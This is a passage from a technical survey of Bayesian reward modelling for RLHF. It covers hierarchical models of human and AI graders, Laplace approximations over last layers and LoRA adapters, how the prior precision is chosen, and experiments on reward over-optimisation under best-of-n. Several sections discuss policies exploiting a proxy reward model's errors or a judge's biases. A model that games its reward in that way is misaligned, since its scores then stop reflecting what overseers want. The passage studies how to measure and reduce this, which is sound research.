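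*EvoLM* (2026) shows why gains from such training are hard to interpret. It compared a policy trained against one 1.7-billion-parameter judge with policies trained against combinations of five judges. The single-judge policy scored highest, at 69.3% against 66.2% to 67.7%, but the same judge had both trained it and assigned the scores. The paper suggests that the extra judges diluted the training signal because their scales did not match. The single-judge policy may also have learned its judge's biases, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) avoids this overlap by scoring its trained policies with a larger model used only for evaluation.

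A second judge helps only if it does not share the first judge's biases. Hierarchical models measure each judge only against the panel, so, like the reward-model ensembles described earlier, they cannot detect a bias that the whole panel shares. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which trains policies on the combined scores of several judges, warns of the same problem.

### Models of human raters

Human preference data often include a rater identifier, which standard reward-model training discards. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses it to give each rater a slope a_j and an offset c_j, so that the predicted rating is a_j · r̂(x) + c_j. It estimates both for each rater, then shrinks them towards the population average with the weight ω. It estimates the variances between raters from the spread of the individual fits and sets negative estimates to zero. This differs from type II maximum likelihood but is still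 a plug-in treatment.

Raj tested the method on PRISM, a set of conversations that people from 75 countries rated on a scale from 0 to 100. For 1,394 raters with at least six ratings each, the prediction error on held-out ratings was:

| Calibration | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate fit for each rater | 23.73 |
| Partial pooling | 23.33 |

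With so many raters, plugging in an estimate of the variance adds almost no error. In simulations based on PRISM, Raj found that estimating the variance of the slopes instead of knowing it raised the expected squared error by about 0.2% with 1,394 raters and 4% with 100. For one simulated panel of 100 raters, the error rose by 92%. Raj did not simulate smaller panels, but if the average increase kept growing in inverse proportion to the number of raters, it would reach roughly 80% with five.

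Partial pooling improved predictions for 72% of raters but worsened them for 28%. Raters with few ratings move furthest towards the average, so if they come mostly from underrepresented groups, the method partly erases the differences it was meant to preserve. The Gaussian assumption also matters. On MultiPref, where people gave graded preferences instead of numerical ratings, Raj's formula predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%.

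Like the common shrinkage factor discussed earlier, a positive slope and an offset leave best-of-n selection unchanged but can affect reinforcement learning. In Raj's brief test with 7-billion-parameter policies, the policy trained on the uncorrected reward collapsed once its KL divergence reached 1.0, while the one trained on the corrected reward did not. The change of scale alone could explain part of the difference. In another experiment, Raj relabelled the preference pairs with the corrected reward and used them to train new policies. For one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on pairs from unseen users rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points over seven runs.

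These experiments did use a hierarchical model of raters in training. But every version used a single estimate of each variance, so the experiments cannot show whether averaging over plausible values of each variance would have helped.

### Models of AI graders

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have developed fully Bayesian versions. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models each grader's effect as a draw from a normal distribution, with a separate mean and variance for humans and for AI graders. Its example has three graders of each kind, so the hyper-prior strongly influences both variances. The paper's main equation puts a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1 on the variance, but its list of priors puts it on the standard deviation. In the five-judge example, that difference changed the share of each offset kept from 29% to 51%.

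Dubois and colleagues used only simulated scores, so their finding that the humans were more generous illustrates the method but is not evidence about real graders. They also extended the model to pairwise choices, giving each grader a separate preference for longer answers, which a policy could exploit. The hierarchical and simpler models predicted the simulated scores about equally well. Dubois and colleagues expected this because they had not built a hierarchy into the data.

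*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) applies the same approach to test results, with task domains as the groups. In its first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the statistical model estimated its accuracy at 47% and 84% respectively. The spread between domains had a half-normal hyper-prior with a scale of 0.1 logits. But the two estimates are 1.8 logits apart, so each is about 0.9 logits from their midpoint, nine times the hyper-prior's scale.

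With thousands of questions, the data outweigh this mismatch. With 20 questions per domain and accuracy near 50%, the sampling variance would be about 0.2. With a spread of 0.1, the estimate would then keep only 5% of a domain's deviation from the average, compared with 80% for a spread of 0.9. Luettgau and colleagues recommend their framework particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where such a narrow hyper-prior would do the most harm.

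A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical Bayesian models with simple confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior makes even wrong estimates stable. The comparison did not include a hierarchical model with plug-in variances.

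*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closer to correcting a judge in use. It relates the judge's scores to human scores with a separate slope and offset for each grading rubric, and puts hyper-priors on how much these vary across rubrics. Five human-scored examples per rubric barely constrain a slope on their own, so the model also uses data from the other rubrics to estimate it. If much of the posterior for the slope lies below about 0.3, the paper advises developers to examine the judge's prompt instead of correcting its scores.

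These four projects analyse or correct evaluation scores, but none tests whether a policy trained on the result over-optimises less. A developer who trained a policy this way would also have to re-estimate the judge effects whenever a provider updated a judge model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 AI judges on student essays, compared five pairs of model versions and found that severity shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

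## Approximating the integrals for neural reward models

Hierarchical Bayes integrates over both the weights and α. The integral over α is one-dimensional and easy if the evidence is available at a few values, so nearly all the difficulty for a neural reward model is in the integral over the weights.

### Why there is no exact answer

Even a linear reward model has no exact evidence under the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The integral is

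p(D | α) = ∫ Πᵢ σ(w·Δᵢ) · N(w | 0, I/α) dw,

and a product of logistic functions and a Gaussian has no known integral in closed form. In a neural network the score is also a non-linear function of the weights, so the posterior can have many separate peaks.

The size of neural reward models also makes the integrals hard to approximate. Describing the curvature of the posterior takes one number for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers for a network with 7 billion weights. Numerical integration on a grid fails with far fewer variables. Filippone and Girolami note that it is practical only for a small number of hyperparameters.

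### The Laplace approximation for a last layer

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred at the posterior's peak and matching its curvature there. The simplest version freezes the rest of the network and treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies this to a reward model whose final layer has about 512 weights, few enough to compute the curvature exactly. It uses the resulting uncertainty to decide which comparisons to request from raters.

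For a given α, the calculation has four steps:

1. Find the most probable weights ŵ. With fixed features, the log posterior has a single peak.
2. Compute the curvature of the negative log-likelihood, C = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ, where pᵢ = σ(ŵ·Δᵢ) is the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice.
3. Approximate the posterior by a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance (C + αI)⁻¹. An output with features φ then has a score with mean ŵ·φ and variance φᵀ(C + αI)⁻¹φ.
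4. Approximate the evidence by the volume under the same Gaussian:

log p(D | α) ≈ Σᵢ log pᵢ − (α/2)‖ŵ‖² + (k/2) log α − ½ log det(C + αI).

The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 when the model gives a comparison even odds and 0.01 when it predicts the outcome with 99% probability, so comparisons that the model predicts confidently add little to the curvature.

The variance of a single score also includes uncertainty that is irrelevant to choosing between answers. Comparisons only determine differences between scores, so any feature shared by all answers to a prompt keeps its prior uncertainty. A developer who penalises variance can remove this uncertainty by subtracting the features of a reference answer to the same prompt before applying the formula.

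The approximation is least accurate when raters agree unanimously. Suppose a model has one weight, and raters compared ten pairs of outputs whose feature values differed by 1, preferring the output with the higher value every time. Numerical integration gives the exact figures for this example.

| | Laplace | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight, α = 0.01 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Standard deviation, α = 0.01 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
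| Chance that the weight is negative, α = 0.01 | 10% | 0.002% |
| Log evidence, α = 0.01 | −1.10 | −0.94 |
| Log evidence, α = 1 | −3.55 | −3.54 |

The true posterior falls off steeply on one side and slowly on the other, which a symmetric Gaussian cannot match. The error in the log evidence is small, but it is 0.15 nats larger at α = 0.01 than at α = 1. If 50 independent directions had the same problem, this difference would add up to nearly 8 nats and make α = 0.01 look about 2,000 times less plausible relative to α = 1 than it should.

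### Extending it to low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 8, this reduces the trainable weights from 16.8 million to 65,536. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied the Laplace approximation to the trainable weights and called the method Laplace-LoRA.

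Let θ̂ be the trained adapter weights and J(x) the gradient of the score with respect to them. Near θ̂, the network is approximately linear:

r(x) ≈ r̂(x) + J(x)·(θ − θ̂).

The last-layer formulas then carry over, with J(x) in place of φ(x). The variance of a score is J(x)(C + αI)⁻¹J(x)ᵀ, where C uses the difference in gradients within each pair. This version of C leaves out the network's second derivatives. *laplax* (2025), a paper on a software library for the method, explains that the covariance then stays valid even if training stopped short of the exact peak.

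Predictions should also use the linear formula. Drawing weights from the Gaussian and using them in the original network is known to underfit badly, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026). The Gaussian was built for the linear model, and a typical draw can lie well outside the region where the network behaves linearly.

With rank 8, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has about 6 million adapter weights, so C would still have 3.6 × 10¹³ entries and take up 144 terabytes. Yang and colleagues ignore correlations between layers and approximate each layer's curvature by the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For an adapter, one matrix is only 8 × 8, but the other can be 4,096 × 4,096, so they keep only the larger matrix's leading directions. Memory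 use rose by about 1% to 5%. Computing the curvature ten times during fine-tuning increased the running time by up to 14%, but a developer needs to compute it only once.

The method carries over to reward models because the Bradley–Terry likelihood is a form of binary classification. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) fitted a 70-million-parameter reward model in the usual way, then added a variance to each score. They also averaged the scores of several such models, using a variance formula that treats the models' errors as independent. Under this formula, the average of five models that each have a variance of 1 has a variance of 0.2. But all five learned from the same comparisons. If they are instead alternative solutions drawn from one posterior, the total variance is their average variance, 1, plus the variance of their mean scores, so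 it is at least 1.

### How developers choose the prior precision

In practice, developers choose α after training, either by maximising the approximate evidence or by testing values on held-out data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned with weight decay set to zero, then varied α with the trained weights fixed. The Gaussian is therefore not centred on the most probable point under the prior they later chose. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of Bayesian LoRA methods, calls this centre the maximum-likelihood solution. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes the substitution as common and recommends treating the result as a local estimate around one trained solution.

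With the weights fixed, the evidence still peaks at α = γ/‖θ̂‖², but ‖θ̂‖² now depends on how the model was trained. If the model ranks every training pair correctly and there is no weight decay, the weights keep growing, so α falls as training continues. LoRA usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, and those random values also add to ‖θ̂‖².

The split of scale between A and B is also arbitrary. Doubling B and halving A leaves every score unchanged, but it more than doubles ‖θ̂‖² if A and B had equal squared lengths beforehand. ReLU networks have the same freedom between successive layers, and *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out to address it.

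The pseudocode for the evidence method in Yang and colleagues' appendix omits the inverse in the covariance, reverses the sign of the weight penalty and leaves out the term (k/2) log α. Implementing it as written would push α to infinity. The evidence formula in their main text is correct.

The results suggest that the choice of α can matter more than how many layers the approximation covers. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) on test questions for three reasoning benchmarks.

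| Benchmark, and how they chose α | Trained weights only | Laplace on last layer | Laplace on all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (small), evidence | 3.15 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Winogrande (small), validation | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Winogrande (medium), evidence | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
| Winogrande (medium), validation | 2.43 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA, evidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| OpenBookQA, validation | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

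When Yang and colleagues chose α by evidence, the last-layer version barely improved on the trained weights in two of the three cases. When they chose α by validation, it nearly matched the full version. The validation runs trained on only 80% of the data and stopped at a different point, so the comparison with the evidence runs is not clean. Still, on the medium Winogrande set, the last-layer version improved more in the validation run, which started from worse trained weights, so choosing α by evidence probably gave a poor value for the last layer.

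### Averaging over α on a grid

A developer with a last-layer approximation can average over α at little extra cost. Statisticians have long used the same combination of an inner Laplace approximation and an outer numerical integral, under the name integrated nested Laplace approximation. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) keeps the inner step but samples the hyperparameters instead of placing them on a grid. For a reward model with a single α, a grid is simpler:

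1. Train the reward model, freeze everything below the last layer, and store the feature difference Δᵢ for each comparison.
2. Find the α with the highest evidence, and compute γ there. Place nine values of log α around it, √(2/γ) apart.
3. At each α_j, refit the last layer to get ŵ_j, starting from the solution at the neighbouring value. Compute C_j and the approximate log evidence.
4. Add the log of the hyper-prior density for log α, subtract the largest total so that the exponentials do not underflow, then exponentiate and normalise to get the weights ω_j. If either end of the grid has more than about 1% of the weight, extend it.
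5. For each new output, compute the mean μ_j and variance v_j at every α_j, then combine them:

m = Σⱼ ω_j μ_j, and v = Σⱼ ω_j (v_j + μ_j²) − m².

The grid spacing matters because log α has a posterior standard deviation of 0.2 at γ = 50, so a grid with one value per factor of ten could miss the peak. At γ = 3, nine values cover a factor of about 26 in either direction. The hyper-prior must still be proper.

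With 100,000 comparisons and 512 features, each refitting step takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations, so the whole grid takes seconds on a modern graphics processor. Scoring a new output still requires only one pass through the network, because all nine last layers share the same features.

MacKay's one-term correction is cheaper still. It needs a single fit at the best value α̂ and one extra vector,

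u = α̂(C + α̂I)⁻¹ŵ,

which gives the rate at which the weights shrink as log α rises. Each output's variance then increases by (2/γ)(u·φ)². The expression for u also holds for the Bradley–Terry likelihood, provided that C is the curvature at ŵ.

The correction requires only one dot product per output, but it leaves the mean score unchanged and has no effect in directions that no comparison covers. These limitations matter little when γ is large. When γ is below about 10, the grid is worth the small amount of extra computation, especially if the developer plans to penalise uncertainty.

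Refitting the adapters at every α takes far more computation. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took between 2.3 and 4.7 hours each, so nine would take 21 to 42 hours. Every new output would also need nine passes through the network. In best-of-n sampling, where a developer may score thousands of answers per prompt, these repeated passes could take more computation than training.

### Sampling, variational methods and ensembles

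Other methods approximate one integral or both:

| Method | Integral over the weights | Integral over α |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace with the best α | Gaussian around one solution | None |
| Laplace on a grid | Gaussian at each α | Weighted sum |
| Pseudo-marginal sampling | Random estimate at each α | Markov chain |
| Variational inference | Gaussian fitted during training | Usually none |
| Deep ensemble | Several trained solutions | None |
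| Hyperparameter ensemble | Several trained solutions | Several chosen settings |

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a long sequence of values whose distribution approaches the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues used it only for the integral over the weights. One could also sample α by alternately updating the weights with α fixed and α with the weights fixed, but Filippone and Girolami found that such chains move very slowly, because the hyperparameters can barely change while the inner variables are fixed.

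For a last layer with 4,096 weights, fixing the weights determines log α to within about √(2/4096), or 0.02. If γ is 50, the posterior for log α is nine times as wide as that, so the chain would need on the order of a hundred alternations to produce each independent value of α.

Pseudo-marginal sampling avoids this by moving α without conditioning on one set of weights. At each proposed α, it draws weights w₁, …, w_S from an approximate posterior q, such as the Laplace Gaussian, and estimates the evidence as

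p̂(D | α) = (1/S) Σₛ p(D | wₛ) · p(wₛ | α) / q(wₛ).

The chain accepts or rejects the proposal using this estimate in place of the true evidence. Because the estimate is right on average, the chain still converges to the exact posterior for α, however few draws go into each estimate. Noise in the estimate slows convergence, and in millions of dimensions it would make the chain stall. The method is therefore a realistic check on the Laplace evidence for a small last layer, but not for a full set of adapters.

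Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and adjusts its parameters during training to get as close as possible to the posterior. *BLoB* (2024) does this for low-rank adapters. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that BLoB gives each element of A an independent Gaussian and leaves B without uncertainty. All the uncertainty in the layer's output therefore lies in the few directions that B spans. There would be no extra variance in any other direction, even if an optimiser exploited an error there. Variational training also produces a lower bound on the evidence, which researchers could in principle use to choose α, but earlier attempts gave worse results.

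A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starts. It can reach separate peaks of the posterior, which a single Laplace approximation cannot, but it has only as many samples as members. On the small Winogrande set, Yang and colleagues' ensemble of three adapters reduced the negative log-likelihood from 3.15 to 2.46, while Laplace on all adapters reached 0.60. All three ensemble members used the same hyperparameters.

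In *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) vary both the random initialisation and settings such as weight decay. They run a random search, retrain the promising settings several times, and keep the combination of models that best predicts held-out data. This covers both sources of variation, but it selects models for how well they complement each other instead of weighting them by posterior probability. For a reward model, it also has the weakness of held-out comparisons described earlier.

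### Can developers trust the evidence in deep networks?

All the evidence-based methods depend on an estimate of the evidence that nobody can check exactly in a large network. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) makes the best case for trusting it. They gave each layer its own prior precision and updated all the precisions every few passes through the data by following the gradient of the Laplace evidence. With Kronecker factors, this roughly doubled the training time. On a small regression problem, runs from three very different starting values all reached the precision that a grid search found best.

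On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method raised a convolutional network's test accuracy from 77.4% to 80.5% and a residual network's from 83.7% to 86.1%. The baselines used cross-validation or published settings. Some of the gain may come from using a separate precision for each layer, which cross-validation could hardly tune.

Immer and colleagues also ranked about 40 architectures on each of three image data sets. The rank correlation between evidence and test accuracy was 97% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 69% on FashionMNIST, where the evidence was often higher for much smaller networks that were slightly less accurate. These correlations are across architectures, so they give little information about choosing α within one.

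Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that the evidence is only loosely related to how well a trained model will predict. The log evidence sums the log-probabilities of successive predictions, including the earliest ones, made when the model had seen almost no data.

Suppose the data determine 50 weights well, each with a value near 1. The log evidence is about 205 lower under a prior with standard deviation 100 than under one with standard deviation 1, yet after enough comparisons the two priors lead to nearly identical predictions. Most of the gap comes from early comparisons, where the wide prior gives extreme scores high probability.

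Lotfi and colleagues propose leaving out the early terms and scoring only the later predictions. They report that this conditional version tracks generalisation over a range of data sizes, while the full evidence does not. They also conclude that the known link between the evidence and PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how far test error can exceed training error, does not justify using the evidence to tune hyperparameters.

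The objection is weaker than it looks for a reward model, because the posterior is just the prior in directions that no comparison covers, so a developer wants to know which prior fits best. The conditional evidence would be the same for both priors in the example, even though one allows scores a hundred times as large in those directions. The full evidence distinguishes them, but the result is useful only if the covered and uncovered weights share one prior.

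The most direct recent test of using the Bayesian evidence to set the prior precision gave an unfavourable result. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on four text-classification tasks with 64 to 4,096 examples. Every method used the same trained weights and the same Laplace curvature, so only the prior precision differed. Their method estimates the prior precision before training, from the pretrained model's errors. If one adapter update explains all the labels, examples whose predictions respond similarly to changes in the weights should have errors in the same direction, and the strength of that pattern indicates how large the update is likely to be.

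This estimate gave a lower test negative log-likelihood than maximising the evidence in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. With 64 examples, maximising the evidence gave worse predictions than the pretrained model alone. Validation did better than either, by a further 0.03 to 0.09 nats per example. Maximising the evidence also did worse in all 34 runs that used the uncertainty to recognise text from a different task after training on reviews, but on news articles it did best with 4,096 examples. An uncertainty penalty needs a similar ability to recognise unfamiliar text, so maximising the evidence may also work poorly for reward models when there is little data.

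The new method isn't yet a ready replacement. It needs a pretrained model whose outputs already suit the task, whereas a reward model usually starts with a new scoring layer. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues also found that the best α fell roughly in inverse proportion to the adapter's rank, faster than their theory of the prior predicted. They attribute the difference to the linear approximation they used for predictions. The best α therefore partly compensates for the approximation, and a hyper-prior chosen for one rank may not suit another.

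### What a poor estimate does to each treatment

Errors in the approximate log evidence matter only if they vary with α, because a constant error cancels when a developer compares settings. If the error does vary, type II maximum likelihood selects the wrong α, and hierarchical Bayes gives most of its weight to values near it. If the errors at two settings differ by 3 nats, the settings' relative weight changes by a factor of about 20.

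Averaging also depends on the width of the evidence peak, which type II does not use. If the approximation makes the peak too narrow, the average puts nearly all its weight on one value and gives no protection. If it makes the peak too wide, the result depends mostly on the hyper-prior.

Errors of a few nats are small compared with the total log evidence. For residual networks on CIFAR-10, Immer and colleagues report a log evidence of −0.717 per training image with Kronecker factors and −0.876 with a less compute-intensive diagonal approximation. Over 50,000 images, the difference is about 8,000 nats. Each figure comes from networks tuned with that approximation, so the difference is not all error, and much of the error may cancel between settings. But for averaging, the remaining error must be smaller than about 1 nat.

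A developer can check for errors by computing the evidence for the same trained model with two approximations and comparing how each estimate changes with α. If the two estimates peak at different values of α, averaging over α using either one will make the result look more precise than it is.

### Features learned under a single α

A last-layer grid averages over α in the last layer only. The layers below it learned their features under one regularisation setting, and every grid point uses those features. If strong weight decay kept the network from learning that very long answers are bad, a smaller α in the last layer cannot add the missing feature. The grid therefore measures uncertainty about how to weigh the features, but not about which features a differently regularised network would have learned.

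The grid also uses the comparisons twice. Training has already shaped the features to separate preferred from rejected outputs, but the evidence formula treats them as fixed in advance. This overstates how good the features are and can overstate how precisely the data determine α.

A compromise is to train the network at three or four strengths of weight decay and put a separate last-layer grid on each. *Dynamic Online Ensembles of Basis Expansions* (Waxman and Djurić, 2024) shows that evidence weighting works for linear models built on entirely different features, since each model's evidence is computed from its own predictions. To weight the networks fairly, the developer could train the features on half of the comparisons and compute the evidence on the other half. This resembles the conditional evidence that Lotfi and colleagues recommend and takes three or four training runs instead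 of nine, but each network learns its features from half as many comparisons.

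## What experiments on reward models show

A Bayesian reward model can outperform an ordinary one for three reasons. Averaging or a good prior may make the scores themselves more accurate. The model may also estimate the uncertainty in its weights, which lets a developer penalise outputs whose scores are uncertain. Finally, it may account for uncertainty about hyperparameters such as α. Experiments often combine better scores with uncertainty about the weights, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the results.

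Nobody appears to have published an experiment that switches a reward model from type II maximum likelihood to averaging over hyperparameters, keeps everything else the same, and measures over-optimisation. Existing experiments show how much developers can gain from Bayesian methods while using a single value for each hyperparameter.

### Ensembles and Laplace approximations under best-of-n

The early work used ensembles. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues but replaced the single proxy with several trained from different random seeds. They combined the proxies' scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or penalising disagreement, and found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation. Only the last two rules use uncertainty, and none of the three accounts for uncertainty about hyperparameters.

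In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang and colleagues used a similar design to test a Laplace approximation over low-rank adapters. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxy had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on human preferences in AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, labelled pairs of answers to train the proxy. They then sampled 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and applied best-of-n.

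With the proxy's ordinary scores, the gold reward started to fall at large n. Subtracting a multiple k of either the standard deviation or the variance from these scores gave considerably higher gold rewards. The two penalties performed about equally well, though the variance was perhaps slightly better, especially at smaller n. The penalty also lowered the selected answers' scores more as n grew. This is a good sign, since stronger selection should favour answers unlike the training data, about which the proxy is less certain.

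The Laplace approximation leaves each mean score unchanged, so any difference between the penalised and ordinary versions must come from the penalty on uncertainty about the weights. The experiment does not show whether the penalty had to be Bayesian. A simpler one, such as a penalty on length, might have removed some of the same bad answers.

The size of the benefit at large n is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues plot normalised gold rewards for several values of k, and a developer without a gold model could not choose the best k from such a plot. Their method of estimating the curves also matters. Rather than draw new samples for every n, they average over all subsets of n answers from the N they collected. If the answers are in increasing order of proxy score, answer i wins in a share

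C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. At n = 12,500 there is only one subset per prompt, so the estimate depends on a single answer to each prompt. The curve is therefore noisiest where over-optimisation is strongest. The KL divergence at that point is about 8.4 nats by the usual formula, which Yang and colleagues note is only an upper bound.

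The mean of an ensemble of proxies clearly beat one proxy in this experiment too, and adding a Laplace variance to each member improved the results further. However, the combined variance comes from the formula criticised earlier, which treats the members' errors as independent. With five equally uncertain members, the variance penalty at a given k is only a fifth as large as for one proxy. The combined method therefore relies more on better scores and less on the penalty than its name suggests. The paper's conclusion also claims a benefit in reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-n.

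Yang and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with a single precision α, and their formulas do not average over it. Trying several values of k partly makes up for this, because averaging over α improves on a tuned penalty only where it widens some error bars more than others.

### How good are the uncertainty estimates?

A penalty can only help if the error bars are larger for the outputs that the reward model gets wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, tests this on held-out comparisons and deliberately leaves out optimisation. It compares four methods:

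- 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model
- 8 low-rank adapters, each with its own scoring layer
- 20 random dropout masks, which switch off parts of the final layer's input, in a model trained by Direct Preference Optimization
- a Laplace approximation for a single linear last layer

The base models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but adapters and dropout were tested only on models with up to 4 billion. The three training sets contained about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The test set was RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark mentioned above. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals around the two scores did not overlap. The main measure rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones.

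The Laplace last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the small networks on the smallest training set. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a model already trained on 26 million comparisons helped considerably, especially for the two methods that keep the features frozen. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a missing feature does more harm than a poor value of α.

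*RewardUQ* sets its regularisation strength by grid search on about 1,000 validation comparisons. For the linear last layer, the candidates were 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the selected values covered this whole range across the base models. Either the best strength depends on the base model or the validation data barely determine it, and in both cases a single selected value does not show the uncertainty.

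The equations in *RewardUQ* also contain an inconsistency that shows how little held-out comparisons reveal about α. The training loss averages over comparisons, so a penalty coefficient of 0.01 with 62,000 comparisons corresponds to α = 620. The formula for the posterior precision sums over comparisons but still uses 0.01 as the prior precision. In a direction that no comparison covers, this formula gives a weight standard deviation of 10, whereas the training penalty implies 0.04.

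The formula also omits the factor p(1 − p) from the curvature to save computation. This factor is at most 0.25, so omitting it overstates the information in the data at least fourfold. The error bars are therefore too narrow in well-covered directions and far too wide in uncovered ones, relative to the prior used in training. No single scaling constant can correct both errors. If the software follows the equations, the method that ranked first in most settings had a prior precision that was wrong by a factor of 62,000. An optimiser that searches uncovered directions would be much more sensitive to that error than the benchmark was.

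*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also finds that how well each method works varies with the data set and the measure. On three preference data sets, dropout, ensembles and conformal intervals (which use past errors to set each interval's width without assuming a distribution) generally picked out more reliable predictions than random selection did, and the paper's own method did best.

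Another family of methods, which includes the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), trains the reward model to predict both a mean and a variance for each answer. *RewardUQ* describes such a variance as a measure of noise in the preferences. Penalising it can be useful, but it is different from uncertainty about the weights. Collecting more labels narrows the posterior over the weights but does not stop raters from disagreeing about an answer. The predicted variance also doesn't show whether the developer chose the right α.

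### Weighting the members of an ensemble

An ensemble usually gives all its members equal weight. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, tried to weight them by reliability instead. They worked on process reward models, which score each step of a solution by its chance of leading to a correct answer. Their method, BayesianPRM, puts several scoring heads on an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model.

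To create training labels, a language model continues a partial solution N times, and K of the continuations reach the right answer. If head m predicts a success probability r_m, Qiao and colleagues give it the weight

ω_m ∝ [r_m^K · (1 − r_m)^(N−K)]^(1/β₁) · exp(−r_m/β₂).

The first factor in each head's weight is the likelihood of the observed successes, raised to a power that controls its influence. New problems have no success counts, so a second network learns to predict this factor from 20% of the training data. The second factor shifts weight towards the heads with lower predictions. The final score is the weighted mean of the heads' predictions.

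The first factor has the form of Bayes' rule, but the result differs from an ordinary posterior over models, which uses all the data to give each head a single weight across all outputs. BayesianPRM weights the heads separately for each partial solution, based on a prediction of which head will be right there. That may work better in practice, but it is closer to learning when to trust each head than to averaging over unknown weights.

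The shift towards low predictions uses the same adversary as Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic reward. Their formula adds back the adversary's penalty for moving away from the original belief, but BayesianPRM does not. For a Gaussian belief, BayesianPRM therefore lowers the score by σ²/β₂ instead of σ²/(2β₂). In the earlier example with ten reward models and β = 1, the score would be 0.50 rather than 1.43.

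Qiao and colleagues had the base model write 16 solutions to each problem in four benchmarks that combine images with reasoning, and kept the highest-scoring one. The table gives the average accuracy. The two rows with one step removed are averages of the benchmark results in their ablations.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 51.8% |
| Most common answer among 16 | 54.3% |
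| Ordinary process reward model | 55.0% |
| BayesianPRM without the shift to low predictions | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM without the reliability weights | 55.9% |
| Full BayesianPRM | 56.5% |

Removing either step lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, by between 0.5 and 1.1 points. These losses are about the same size as the full method's standard deviations across training seeds, which also ranged from 0.5 to 1.1 points. When Qiao and colleagues removed one step, about half of the improvement over the ordinary model remained, so the ensemble itself may account for some of that improvement. A version with equal weights and no shift would test this directly.

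The shift is also meant to offset a bias in the training labels, which is separate from uncertainty about the weights. Qiao and colleagues point out that these labels often come from a stronger model than the one that later solves the problems. The weaker model may get stuck at a step from which the stronger one usually succeeds, so the scores are too high on average. They found such a bias when a 2-billion-parameter model continued the partial solutions. Lowering every uncertain score partly compensates for this bias, but new labels from the weaker model would remove its cause.

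This is a mild test of over-optimisation. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats, and the reported accuracies are for that one value of n, so they cannot show accuracy rising and then falling as n grows. The hyperparameters are also single values. To keep the heads different, each one includes a fixed random network multiplied by a shared scale, which acts much like the standard deviation of a prior.

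### Priors that change the scores

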